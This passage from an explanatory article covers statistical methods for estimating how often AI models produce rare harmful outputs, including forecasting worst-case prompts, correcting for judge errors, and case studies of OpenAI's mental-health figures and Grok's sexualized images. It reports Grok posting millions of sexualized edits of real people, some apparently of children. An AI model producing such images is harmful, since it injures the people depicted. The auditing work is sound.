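|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the second measured probability had been 0.005% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.6%.

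To test the method, the researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest harm probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The straight-line method was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. With 1,000 test prompts, the straight-line method's average error fell to a factor of between 16 and 29.

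They also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it tends to overestimate, which is the more cautious error.

For most of this work, "harmful" meant that the model produced one particular sentence, whose probability the researchers could calculate directly. They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku that was closer to what an auditor would do. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and used a keyword to identify harmful responses. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average. For this test, the researchers selected substances for which none of the first 100 prompts had a harm probability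 above 50%, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt in the larger set would exceed 50%.

The straight line is an assumption about untested prompts. Suppose one user in 50,000 knows a trick that reliably defeats the model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including that trick, while 100,000 real prompts have an 86% chance. If the test misses the trick, its ten highest scores won't reflect it. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and gave no uncertainty estimates.

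Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using importance sampling to estimate the harm probability of each prompt. They had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, then used 30% of the 7,725 versions to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because, with a random split, nearly every request would have had rewordings in both groups. The "unseen" prompts were therefore mostly rewordings of requests already represented in the 30%.

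### Scoring the estimates

Comparing these methods requires test cases with known answers. Wu and Hilton created the standard set in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They fed random strings of tokens to three very small models and measured how often a particular token was the most likely next one. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but gave each estimation method only 65,536 inputs.

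They compared importance sampling, which here searches for inputs that trigger the token, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. The best extrapolation method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the internal state for each input into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, assuming the parts are independent. Importance sampling performed best, and both approaches beat direct sampling.

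Wu and Hilton nevertheless expected searching to fail in some cases, such as when a model outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They also conceded that a single token is an unrealistic target, because a developer worried about one token could block it.

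*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated Wu and Hilton's comparison with a different scoring rule, and a different method scored best. Squared error barely penalizes bad estimates of tiny probabilities. If the true rate is one in 10 million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 0.00000000000001, which looks nearly perfect. Wu and Hilton had used a score based on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate, which is infinite when the estimate is zero. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true rates, which a real auditor would not have.

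The new rule gives an estimate p of a true probability q the following penalty:

B(q, p) = ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. The researchers multiply the penalty by q^(α−2), so that being wrong by a factor of ten costs about the same for a common event as for a rare one. The rule is "proper," meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest probability. Ignoring ε, the penalties for a tenfold error are:

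| α | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Wu and Hilton's score) | 1.4 | 6.7 |

Parulekar and Liu also entered their own multilevel splitting method, which works on the model's internal activity instead of text. The next table gives average losses for the models with one, two and four layers, where lower is better.

| Method | Equal penalties (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
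|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,020, 860 |
| Importance sampling, two versions | 225 to 707 | 83,800 to 538,000 |

Importance sampling dropped to last place because it often found no triggering input and returned zero. Fixing a bug in QLD's original code also improved QLD's results. Multilevel splitting was the most accurate method, or roughly tied, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. QLD did best when underestimates were penalized more heavily, mainly because it usually overestimates.

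The advantage of multilevel splitting is less certain than the table suggests. When an output has a one-in-a-billion probability, even 4.3 billion inputs produce it only about four times, so the "true" probabilities are rough estimates. When the researchers removed the least reliable of these, multilevel splitting no longer consistently beat QLD under equal penalties. Multilevel splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long to run.

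The right penalty for estimation errors depends on how the estimate will be used. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release should worry most about underestimates, while a watchdog about to accuse a company in public also has good reason to worry about overestimates. Both should choose the penalty before comparing methods, because someone who has already seen the results can pick a penalty that favors a particular method.

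### What an auditor can do with only a chat interface

Most of these methods are out of reach for outsiders.

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Direct sampling | A chat interface |
| Path sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | An API that continues a partly written response |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Token likelihoods, or many responses to each prompt |
| Importance sampling of responses (Angell and colleagues) | The target's likelihood for text another model wrote; the published version needs the weights |
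| Importance sampling of inputs (Wu and Hilton) | The model's weights |
| QLD and multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | The model's weights and internal activity |

Dorman and colleagues say that researchers can use their method through standard APIs. This holds only if the API accepts the first half of a response and has the model continue that response. A chat window generally treats pasted text as a new message from the user, which changes the probabilities of the model's next words.

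An auditor with only a chat window can still sample directly and report an exact bound, and can also apply importance sampling to the prompts. Given a collection of real prompts such as WildChat, the auditor can select risky-looking ones more often and weight the results using the known selection probabilities, as in stratified sampling. This reduces the number of responses wasted on harmless requests, such as those for recipes, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to fail on a given prompt.

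An auditor can extrapolate from chat responses alone if they can collect enough of them. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping prompts that are unlikely to be among the worst. The auditor should then collect fresh responses to the remaining prompts, because the highest scores in a first round are partly due to luck. For example, if 1,000 prompts all have a true harm rate of 1% and the auditor collects 100 responses to each, there is a 97% chance that at least one prompt will show a rate of 5% or more. A line fitted to these first-round scores would wrongly predict a tail of prompts with high harm rates.

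Running the more powerful methods on an open-weight model gives an estimate for that model only. For a closed model, the auditor has to persuade the developer to run the calculation or grant deeper access.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Confidence intervals from these methods, like others, cover only sampling error. Parulekar and Liu repeated their estimates five times for each of 264 targets. In most test settings, repeated runs of multilevel splitting typically agreed within a factor of about 1.3, but the typical error against the true value ranged from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the setting. An auditor who judged the method's accuracy by the agreement between runs would be badly overconfident.

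Most of that error came from the assumptions. In one of the hardest settings, Parulekar and Liu varied how often their statistical model allowed for extreme internal states and checked 12 targets each time. When the model assumed an ordinary bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were too low by a factor of 1,000 or more, but none were with the most generous allowance for extreme states. An auditor should therefore repeat the calculation under several defensible assumptions and publish the full range of results, separately from the sampling interval.

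For importance sampling, this means using more than one less safe model and reporting the number of harmful draws and the share of the estimate from the largest weight. For methods that gradually alter responses, Dorman and colleagues compared their results with those from the first half of each run. In the tails, some estimates changed by nearly their full value, so they claimed only that these were probably of the right order of magnitude. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole runs, because successive responses within a run are too similar to count as independent.

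The most persuasive check is a direct sample large enough to contain a few harmful responses. In the earlier example, importance sampling gave a rate of one in 10,000 when the true rate was four in 10,000, because it missed the harmful stories. A direct sample of 20,000 responses would contain about eight harmful ones on average, rather than the predicted two, and reading them would reveal the stories. When the rate is too low for a direct sample to contain harmful responses, the auditor can test the method on a more common harm and publish the upper bound from direct sampling beside the estimate. If 20,000 direct responses contain no harm and the model-based estimate is one in 10 million, the direct sample supports only a rate below about one in 6,700, and the auditor should tell readers that the lower figure depends on the model.

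## Errors in deciding which outputs are harmful

Every estimate so far depends on a judge, either a person or a model, to decide which outputs are harmful, and both kinds of judge make mistakes. When harm is rare, false alarms and misses don't cancel out. If 0.05% of outputs are harmful, there are about 2,000 harmless outputs the judge could wrongly flag for every harmful one it could miss.

### How a good judge gets a rare harm wrong

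A judge's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it does not flag. The false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity. Suppose a judge with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity labels 1 million outputs, of which 500 are harmful.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 475 | 9,995 | 10,470 |
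| Not flagged | 25 | 989,505 | 989,530 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags 1.05% of outputs, 21 times the true rate, and fewer than 1 in 20 of its flags are correct. Nearly all of the error comes from false alarms. If the judge's sensitivity fell to 50%, it would still flag 1.02% of outputs.

For this reason, Dobi and colleagues write the instructions for Pinterest's labeling model to minimize false alarms while keeping sensitivity at or above a set minimum. They also treat a sudden rise in measured harm as suspect until they have relabeled the same items and experts have checked the ones that most influence the estimate.

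Low sensitivity matters most when the judge flags almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that checked AI agents handling transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. A near-zero flag rate from such a judge is weak evidence that harmful outputs are rare. If it flags none of 10,000 outputs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the share it would flag. With a sensitivity of 20%, the upper bound on the harmful share is 0.15%. The auditor can calculate this second bound only if someone has measured the judge's sensitivity.

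### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening. Let π be the true prevalence, p the share of outputs the judge flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flagged outputs consist of detected harm and false alarms:

p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives p = (1 − Sp) + π(Se + Sp − 1), so:

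π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01047 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00047/0.94, which equals the true rate of 0.05%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when the denominator is zero. That happens when a judge flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so its labels give no information about which outputs are harmful.

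The correction works perfectly here because the example assumes that the auditor knows the judge's error rates exactly. A real auditor has to estimate them from outputs that people have also labeled. If the judge wrongly flags 5 of 500 harmless outputs, the best estimate of its false-positive rate is 1%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The corrected prevalence varies greatly across that range.

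| If the false-positive rate is | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.79% |
| 0.9% | 0.16% |
| 1.0% | 0.05% |
| 1.1% | −0.06% |
| 2.3% | −1.35% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate can triple the estimate or make it negative. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warned that correcting COVID-19 infection surveys for test errors often gives negative prevalences, and that researchers commonly apply the correction as if they knew the test's accuracy with certainty.

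### Carrying the judge's uncertainty into the interval

An honest interval has to include the uncertainty about the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this approximate variance for the corrected estimate:

Var(π̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π̂)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π̂² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of outputs the judge labeled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs used to test it. With n = 1 million, m₀ = 500 and m₁ = 100, the standard error is 0.47 percentage points, more than nine times the prevalence. The specificity term accounts for over 99.9% of the variance, so running the judge on another million outputs would barely reduce the standard error.

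Resampling is another way to combine these uncertainties. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. In a test, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers drew a new sample of papers, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on those test results, and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval.

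For the judge with 5 errors in 500, this recipe gives roughly −1.0% to 0.9%, which an auditor would report as 0% to 0.9%. A Bayesian analysis rules out negative prevalences, but its interval would still run from near zero to about 0.8%. The recipe fails if the judge made no errors in its test, because every resampled specificity is then 100% and the interval leaves out the uncertainty about specificity. Drawing the specificity from a beta distribution, as in the Jeffreys interval, avoids this.

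Standard software may leave out uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* lists several common intervals for a corrected prevalence, most of which treat both as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval includes this uncertainty but performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

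More human labels can solve the problem, but it takes many of them. To reduce the margin of error to the size of the 0.05% prevalence itself, people would have to check the judge on about 170,000 harmless outputs. They could get the same margin without the judge by labeling a simple random sample of only about 7,700 outputs. When false alarms greatly outnumber real cases, it is usually better to use the judge to choose which outputs people read, as in stratified sampling, than to count its flags and correct the total.

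Pinterest leaves its estimate uncorrected until the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.05%, that threshold is 0.005%, and a judge would have to label 60,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm to show that its false-positive rate was lower. Those outputs also have to resemble the ones in the audit, because a judge will probably raise more false alarms on tricky but harmless questions about drugs than on recipes and homework. Dobi and colleagues avoid this mismatch by testing their judge on a random subset of the sample used for the estimate.

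### Why accuracy and F1 scores are not enough

Developers often summarize a classifier's performance with one number, such as accuracy or an F1 score. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flags that are right) and R is recall (also called sensitivity). An auditor can't work out from either number alone how many false alarms to expect in real traffic.

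The next table compares two hypothetical judges, first on a test set where half the outputs are harmful, then on a log where 0.05% are.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| Specificity | 99% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the test set | 97% | 97% |
| F1 on the test set | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Share of the log flagged | 1.05% | 5.05% |
| F1 on the log | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The judges look equally good on the test set, but B flags nearly five times as many outputs in the log. A's F1 score also falls from 0.97 on the test set to 0.09 in the log, because precision depends on how common the harm is. Readers can't correct the estimate if an auditor publishes only an F1 score.

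A single score for how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy can be just as misleading. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared models used as content moderators. OLMo-2-7B had the best overall calibration but also the highest miss rate. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence was well judged on harmful items but badly misplaced on the harmless ones it wrongly flagged. For a rare harm, Llama's kind of error would inflate the estimate far more.

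### Combining machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The judge labels the whole log, and people label a random subset. The auditor then subtracts the judge's average error in the subset:

π̂ = p_log − (p_subset − h_subset)

In this formula, p_log and p_subset are the shares of the full log and of the labeled subset that the judge flags, and h_subset is the share of the subset that people find harmful. Suppose people label 10,000 of the million outputs and find 5 harmful, while the judge flags 105 of the same 10,000. The judge's rate is then too high by 1 percentage point, and subtracting that from its 1.047% rate on the full log leaves about 0.05%.

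A bad judge doesn't bias this estimate, but it can make it very imprecise. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the judge's influence when its labels are poor:

π̂ = h_subset + λ(p_log − p_subset)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The auditor chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these estimators. For the example, the formulas give the following standard errors, in percentage points.

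| Method | Judge's specificity 99% | Judge's specificity 99.95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human labels alone | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.107 | 0.024 |
| PPI | 0.100 | 0.023 |
| PPI++ | 0.022 | 0.016 |

With the 99% judge, Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI give far worse estimates than ignoring the million machine labels. PPI++ reduces this problem by giving the judge a weight of about 0.045, but it lowers the variance by only 4%. The machine labels become useful when the judge's false-positive rate falls to about the prevalence. With the 99.95% judge, using PPI++ is equivalent to having about 1.8 times as many human labels.

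*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb based on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and human labels. PPI is worthwhile when this value is at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The two judges in the table have values of 0.04 and 0.46.

PPI requires that the human labels used to correct the judge were not also used to develop it, a condition auditors can easily violate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that if the same data are used to train and correct a model, the model's errors look smaller than they are and the confidence interval is too narrow. An auditor who rewrites the judge's instructions until its labels match a set of human labels should therefore collect new human labels for the correction.

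The people must also label a random subset, or one with known selection probabilities. Even with known probabilities, confidence intervals can miss the true rate too often when a model sets those probabilities. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested this on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.1% of the time for both prediction-powered inference (PPI) and simple random sampling. For three methods in which a model chose what to label, coverage was 63% to 82%. The researchers suspect that the model's confident mistakes caused this. It had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability of fraud below 1%, so they were unlikely to enter the sample. When the sample misses them, the estimated fraud rate and its standard error are both too small.

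### How the corrections perform in tests

Most tests of these corrections involve common outcomes. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 machine-labeled answers and 200 human-labeled ones. The Rogan-Gladen interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time across the full range of true rates. Intervals based on the raw judge labels almost never contained it, except at a few rates where false positives and false negatives canceled out.

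They then estimated how often people preferred each of six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers. Coverage was between 95% and 99%. However, for all seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena data, spending the same labeling budget on direct human evaluation would have given lower variance.

Chen and colleagues found that Rogan-Gladen achieved its good coverage partly through very wide intervals. On their own Chatbot Arena data, its nominal 90% intervals always contained the true win rate, but they spanned 76 to 96 percentage points, which is nearly every possible answer. PPI++ intervals spanned 27 to 30 points and had about the right coverage. For some combinations of judge and models, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value. (Their simulations used true rates between 10% and 90%, so none of this shows that the methods work at 0.05%.)

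Rogan-Gladen does have one advantage for rare harms. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the share of positive cases differs between the human-labeled set and the set under study, whereas PPI can become biased. An auditor could therefore test a judge on 500 harmful and 500 harmless outputs, even though a random sample of 1,000 might contain no harmful ones. But the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless outputs must be the same in the labeled set as in the set under study.

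A judge's error rates on one chatbot's answers often don't hold for another's. In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity plus its specificity, minus 1, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, where zero means no better than guessing. Reusing the judge's error rates from one model for the other led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model did better. A watchdog that ranks several chatbots therefore needs human labels for each of them.

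Sometimes an auditor only wants to know whether the harm rate exceeds a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) handles this by converting the limit into a threshold for the judge's flag rate. If the limit is 0.1%, the 99% judge would flag 1.09% of outputs from a system at the limit and 1.05% from a system at half the limit. To tell the two systems apart, the auditor would need to know the judge's false-positive rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

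### Disagreement about what counts as harmful

Human reviewers often disagree and have no procedure for settling disputes. Lee and colleagues assume otherwise and treat human labels as the truth. When a reviewer overlooks a sentence, pointing to it fixes the mistake. But two reviewers who read the same sentence and disagree about whether it encourages self-harm are applying different definitions, and collecting more labels will not produce a single correct rate.

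Overall agreement hides this problem when the harm is rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 10,000 outputs, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 99.9% of the outputs, because both pass almost everything. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 99.8%, so kappa is about 0.5. More simply, the two raters agree on only 5 of the 15 outputs that either of them flagged.

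A high kappa doesn't justify using a model's raw labels. In Arawjo's simulations of studies comparing groups, such as two systems, higher kappa on yes-or-no labels reduced the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist but never eliminated it. For most agreement measures, the risk on five-point ratings was highest at scores between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers conventionally call "almost perfect."

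The auditor in the example could publish a strict and a broad estimate, each with its own interval.

| Definition | Harmful outputs in 10,000 | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flag it | 5 | 0.05% | 0.02% to 0.12% |
| Either reviewer flags it | 15 | 0.15% | 0.08% to 0.25% |

Combining the estimates from the two definitions of harm into a single interval would wrongly suggest that a larger sample could settle which definition to use. It would also help to write both definitions down before labeling, with examples of borderline outputs, so that another team can apply them.

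Many apparent false alarms are borderline cases. When experts at Pinterest review content that the model wrongly flagged, they usually find that it comes close to violating the policy. Pinterest still counts these cases as errors because it measures violations of its written policy. A watchdog with a broader definition of harm could reasonably count some of this content as harmful.

The type of harm also affects how much models agree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges are better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. An audit of financial advice therefore needs more human review than an audit of violent content.

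### OpenAI's mental health figures

The figures that OpenAI published in October 2025 raise most of these issues. The company estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It cautioned that because these conversations are so uncommon, "even small differences in how we measure them can have a ..." In a footnote, it explained that finding a useful share of them meant accepting some false positives, and compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

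That was a good warning, but OpenAI did not publish the information a reader would need to act on it. It gave no confidence intervals, sensitivity or specificity, and did not say whether 0.07% was the raw share of users flagged or a corrected estimate. If it was the raw share, the true figure could be very different. The error rates below are invented, and the totals use ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

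| False-positive rate per user | Sensitivity | True share of users | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.07% | 590,000 |
| 0.05% | 95% | 0.02% | 170,000 |
| 0% | 50% | 0.14% | 1,120,000 |
| 0.05% | 50% | 0.04% | 320,000 |

A classifier could easily produce false positives for about 0.05% of users each week. This would happen if it wrongly flagged one harmless message in 100,000 and a typical user sent 50 messages a week. A published confidence interval would be of little use unless it accounted for such errors.

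OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable. If half of the responses were undesirable, that agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. This shows that experts often disagree about what makes a good response in a crisis. The clinicians were not judging whether users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, so their agreement rate can't be used to assess the accuracy of the 0.07% figure.

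Journalists quickly converted the percentages into numbers of users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that 560,000 users a week showed signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million expressed suicidal intent. Landymore's *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering* put the number discussing suicidal thoughts at 2.4 million, twice 0.15% of 800 million. The article may have added the separate 0.15% of users who showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had noted that its categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

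Landymore also relayed a criticism from *Wired* that OpenAI was relying on its own benchmarks. That is a fair objection to both the company's claims of improvement and its prevalence figures, since OpenAI wrote the definitions and ran the measurements. But Landymore's article presented the figures as a measure of psychosis caused by ChatGPT, which they cannot be, because some users would have had these symptoms anyway. Platformer rightly treated the chatbot's contribution as an open question.

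Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release new data within six months to a year showing whether the harms had become less common. OpenAI released its first report on teen use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), but figures for teenagers alone could not update a rate for all weekly users. Any new overall rate would also be hard to compare with the old one, because OpenAI expects to keep changing its definitions and tools. The company could solve this by running both the 2025 classifier and its new one on recent traffic.

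Transluce, an AI research group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models for an independent evaluation published in August 2026. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with fiction and role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about real use to make the simulations more realistic. The study measured how models respond to people in crisis, so it can't confirm how many such people use ChatGPT.

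### What it would take to check them

An outsider would need OpenAI's written definitions, including how it treats borderline cases, and the raw share of users its system flagged. They would also need independent clinicians to review random samples of flagged and unflagged users without knowing who had been flagged.

Suppose the system flagged 0.07% of users, and clinicians reviewed 500 of them and confirmed signs of psychosis or mania in 300. The detected cases would then be about 0.042% of all users, or 340,000 people a week. If the clinicians also reviewed 10,000 unflagged users and found no cases, the system could still have missed up to 0.03%, or 240,000 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the total would be roughly 300,000 to 600,000.

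This would mean reading a full week of private conversations for each of 10,500 people, nearly all of whom would show no sign of a crisis. OpenAI could reduce the intrusion by removing identifying details, having the clinicians work on its own systems, and releasing only the counts. It could also publish the results of any similar checks it has already done. Even a small table of how often its system and human reviewers agreed, with separate results for flagged and unflagged users, would help readers judge how accurate the 0.07% figure is.

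## From a sample to a total: the estimates of Grok's sexualized images

ChatGPT conversations are private, but Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers publicly through an account on Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, many X users began asking it to edit photographs so that the people in them, mostly women, appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Outsiders could collect and count the images the account posted. Several analyses followed within weeks, and one produced a widely quoted estimate of 3 million sexualized images.

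### Three million from 20,000

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online abuse, estimated the total from a random sample of 20,000 images. It drew the sample from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

| | Images in sample | Share of sample | Estimated total |
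|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images of adults or children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualized images of likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

Each sampled image represents about 231 (3,002,712 divided by 12,995), so the Center must have used a population of about 4,621,334 images.

The table gives no confidence intervals, but they are easy to calculate. Sexualized images were common, so the normal interval works for the first total:

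1.96 × √(0.64975 × 0.35025 / 20,000) = 0.0066, or 0.66 percentage points

Applied to 4.62 million images, that margin is about 30,600 either way, which gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million sexualized images. For the 101 images of children in the sample, the exact interval is about 82 to 123, which scales to 19,000 to 28,300 images in total. The relative margin is 1% for all sexualized images and about 20% for those of children. Halving the margin for images of children would have required a sample of about 80,000 images.

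### Checking the 4.6 million

If the 4.6 million were 5% too high, the estimate of 3 million would be too high by about 150,000, five times the sampling margin.

A second count suggests that the figure is about right. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from December 31 to January 8, and 311,762 in the nine days before that. They used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects X posts. The Center's period began two days earlier than theirs, on December 29, so its count should be between 4.4 and roughly 4.7 million, and it is. But both counts may share a weakness. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that many analytics services get their data through X's own API, and anything missing there would be missing from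 every count based on it.

The sampling frame also covers only part of what Grok produced. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes the population as images Grok posted publicly on X, which excludes images people made privately in the Grok app or on its website. The excluded part may be very large. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026), Musk said that Grok's text-to-image feature had produced 5.5 billion images in 30 days. At that rate, the 4.6 million public images would equal about 0.2% of the feature's output over 11 days. The Center's 65% can't be assumed to hold for the private images, because people may ask for different things in private.

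The estimate of 23,338 sexualized images of children could also be too low because X may have deleted some before the Center collected its data. By January 15, only 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still accessible in posts on X.

### What the judge could have missed

Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that the Center used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to assess whether each image was photorealistic, whether it was sexualized and whether it showed a minor. The model had an F1 score of 95%. That score doesn't separate false alarms from misses, but it does limit their effect on the total, as another form of the F1 formula shows:

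F1 = 2 × correct flags / (flagged images + truly sexualized images)

With an F1 of 95%, the true total would be 2.7 million if all the judge's errors were false alarms and 3.3 million if they were all misses. A mix of both would partly cancel out, putting the total somewhere in between. The judge's errors could therefore shift the estimate by about 300,000 either way, ten times the sampling margin. This assumes the judge did as well on this sample as in the test that produced its F1 score.

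The Center could have narrowed this range by having people label a random 1,000 of the 20,000 images. If it had then used the differences between the human and model labels to correct the model's rate, the combined margin would have been about 80,000 images.

The Center had human reviewers check every image that the model flagged as likely showing a child, to confirm that the person clearly appeared to be under 18. This check removes most false alarms but doesn't find images that the model missed. If the model caught 80% of the relevant images, the true total would be about 29,000 instead of 23,338. A spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the whole sample "manually reviewed," which doesn't match these descriptions of the method.

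The Center counted cartoon-style images of children separately and estimated about 9,900 of them, which corresponds to about 43 images in the sample. The interval around that estimate is roughly 7,200 to 13,400. Adding these images to the 23,338 would raise the total by more than 40%, so including drawings affects the total more than sampling error does.

### Four estimates side by side

Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images in their count, or 41%, were sexualized images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, one to find images of women and the other to classify those images as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. If the 525,000 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 1.8 million would be only about 6,000 images.

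The European nonprofit AI Forensics had already published *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to describe 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December and New Year's Day. Gemini classified 53% of them as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. Bouchaud gave no total for X and wrote that the collection was not exhaustive and that the conclusions applied only to the data collected.

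The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analyzed a single day and found that the Grok account generated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

| Estimate | Period | Images examined | What counted | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec 29 to Jan 8 | Random 20,000 of 4.6 million | Photorealistic people in sexual situations or revealing clothing, including swimwear | GPT-4.1-mini; people checked images flagged as children | 65%, or 3.0 million images |
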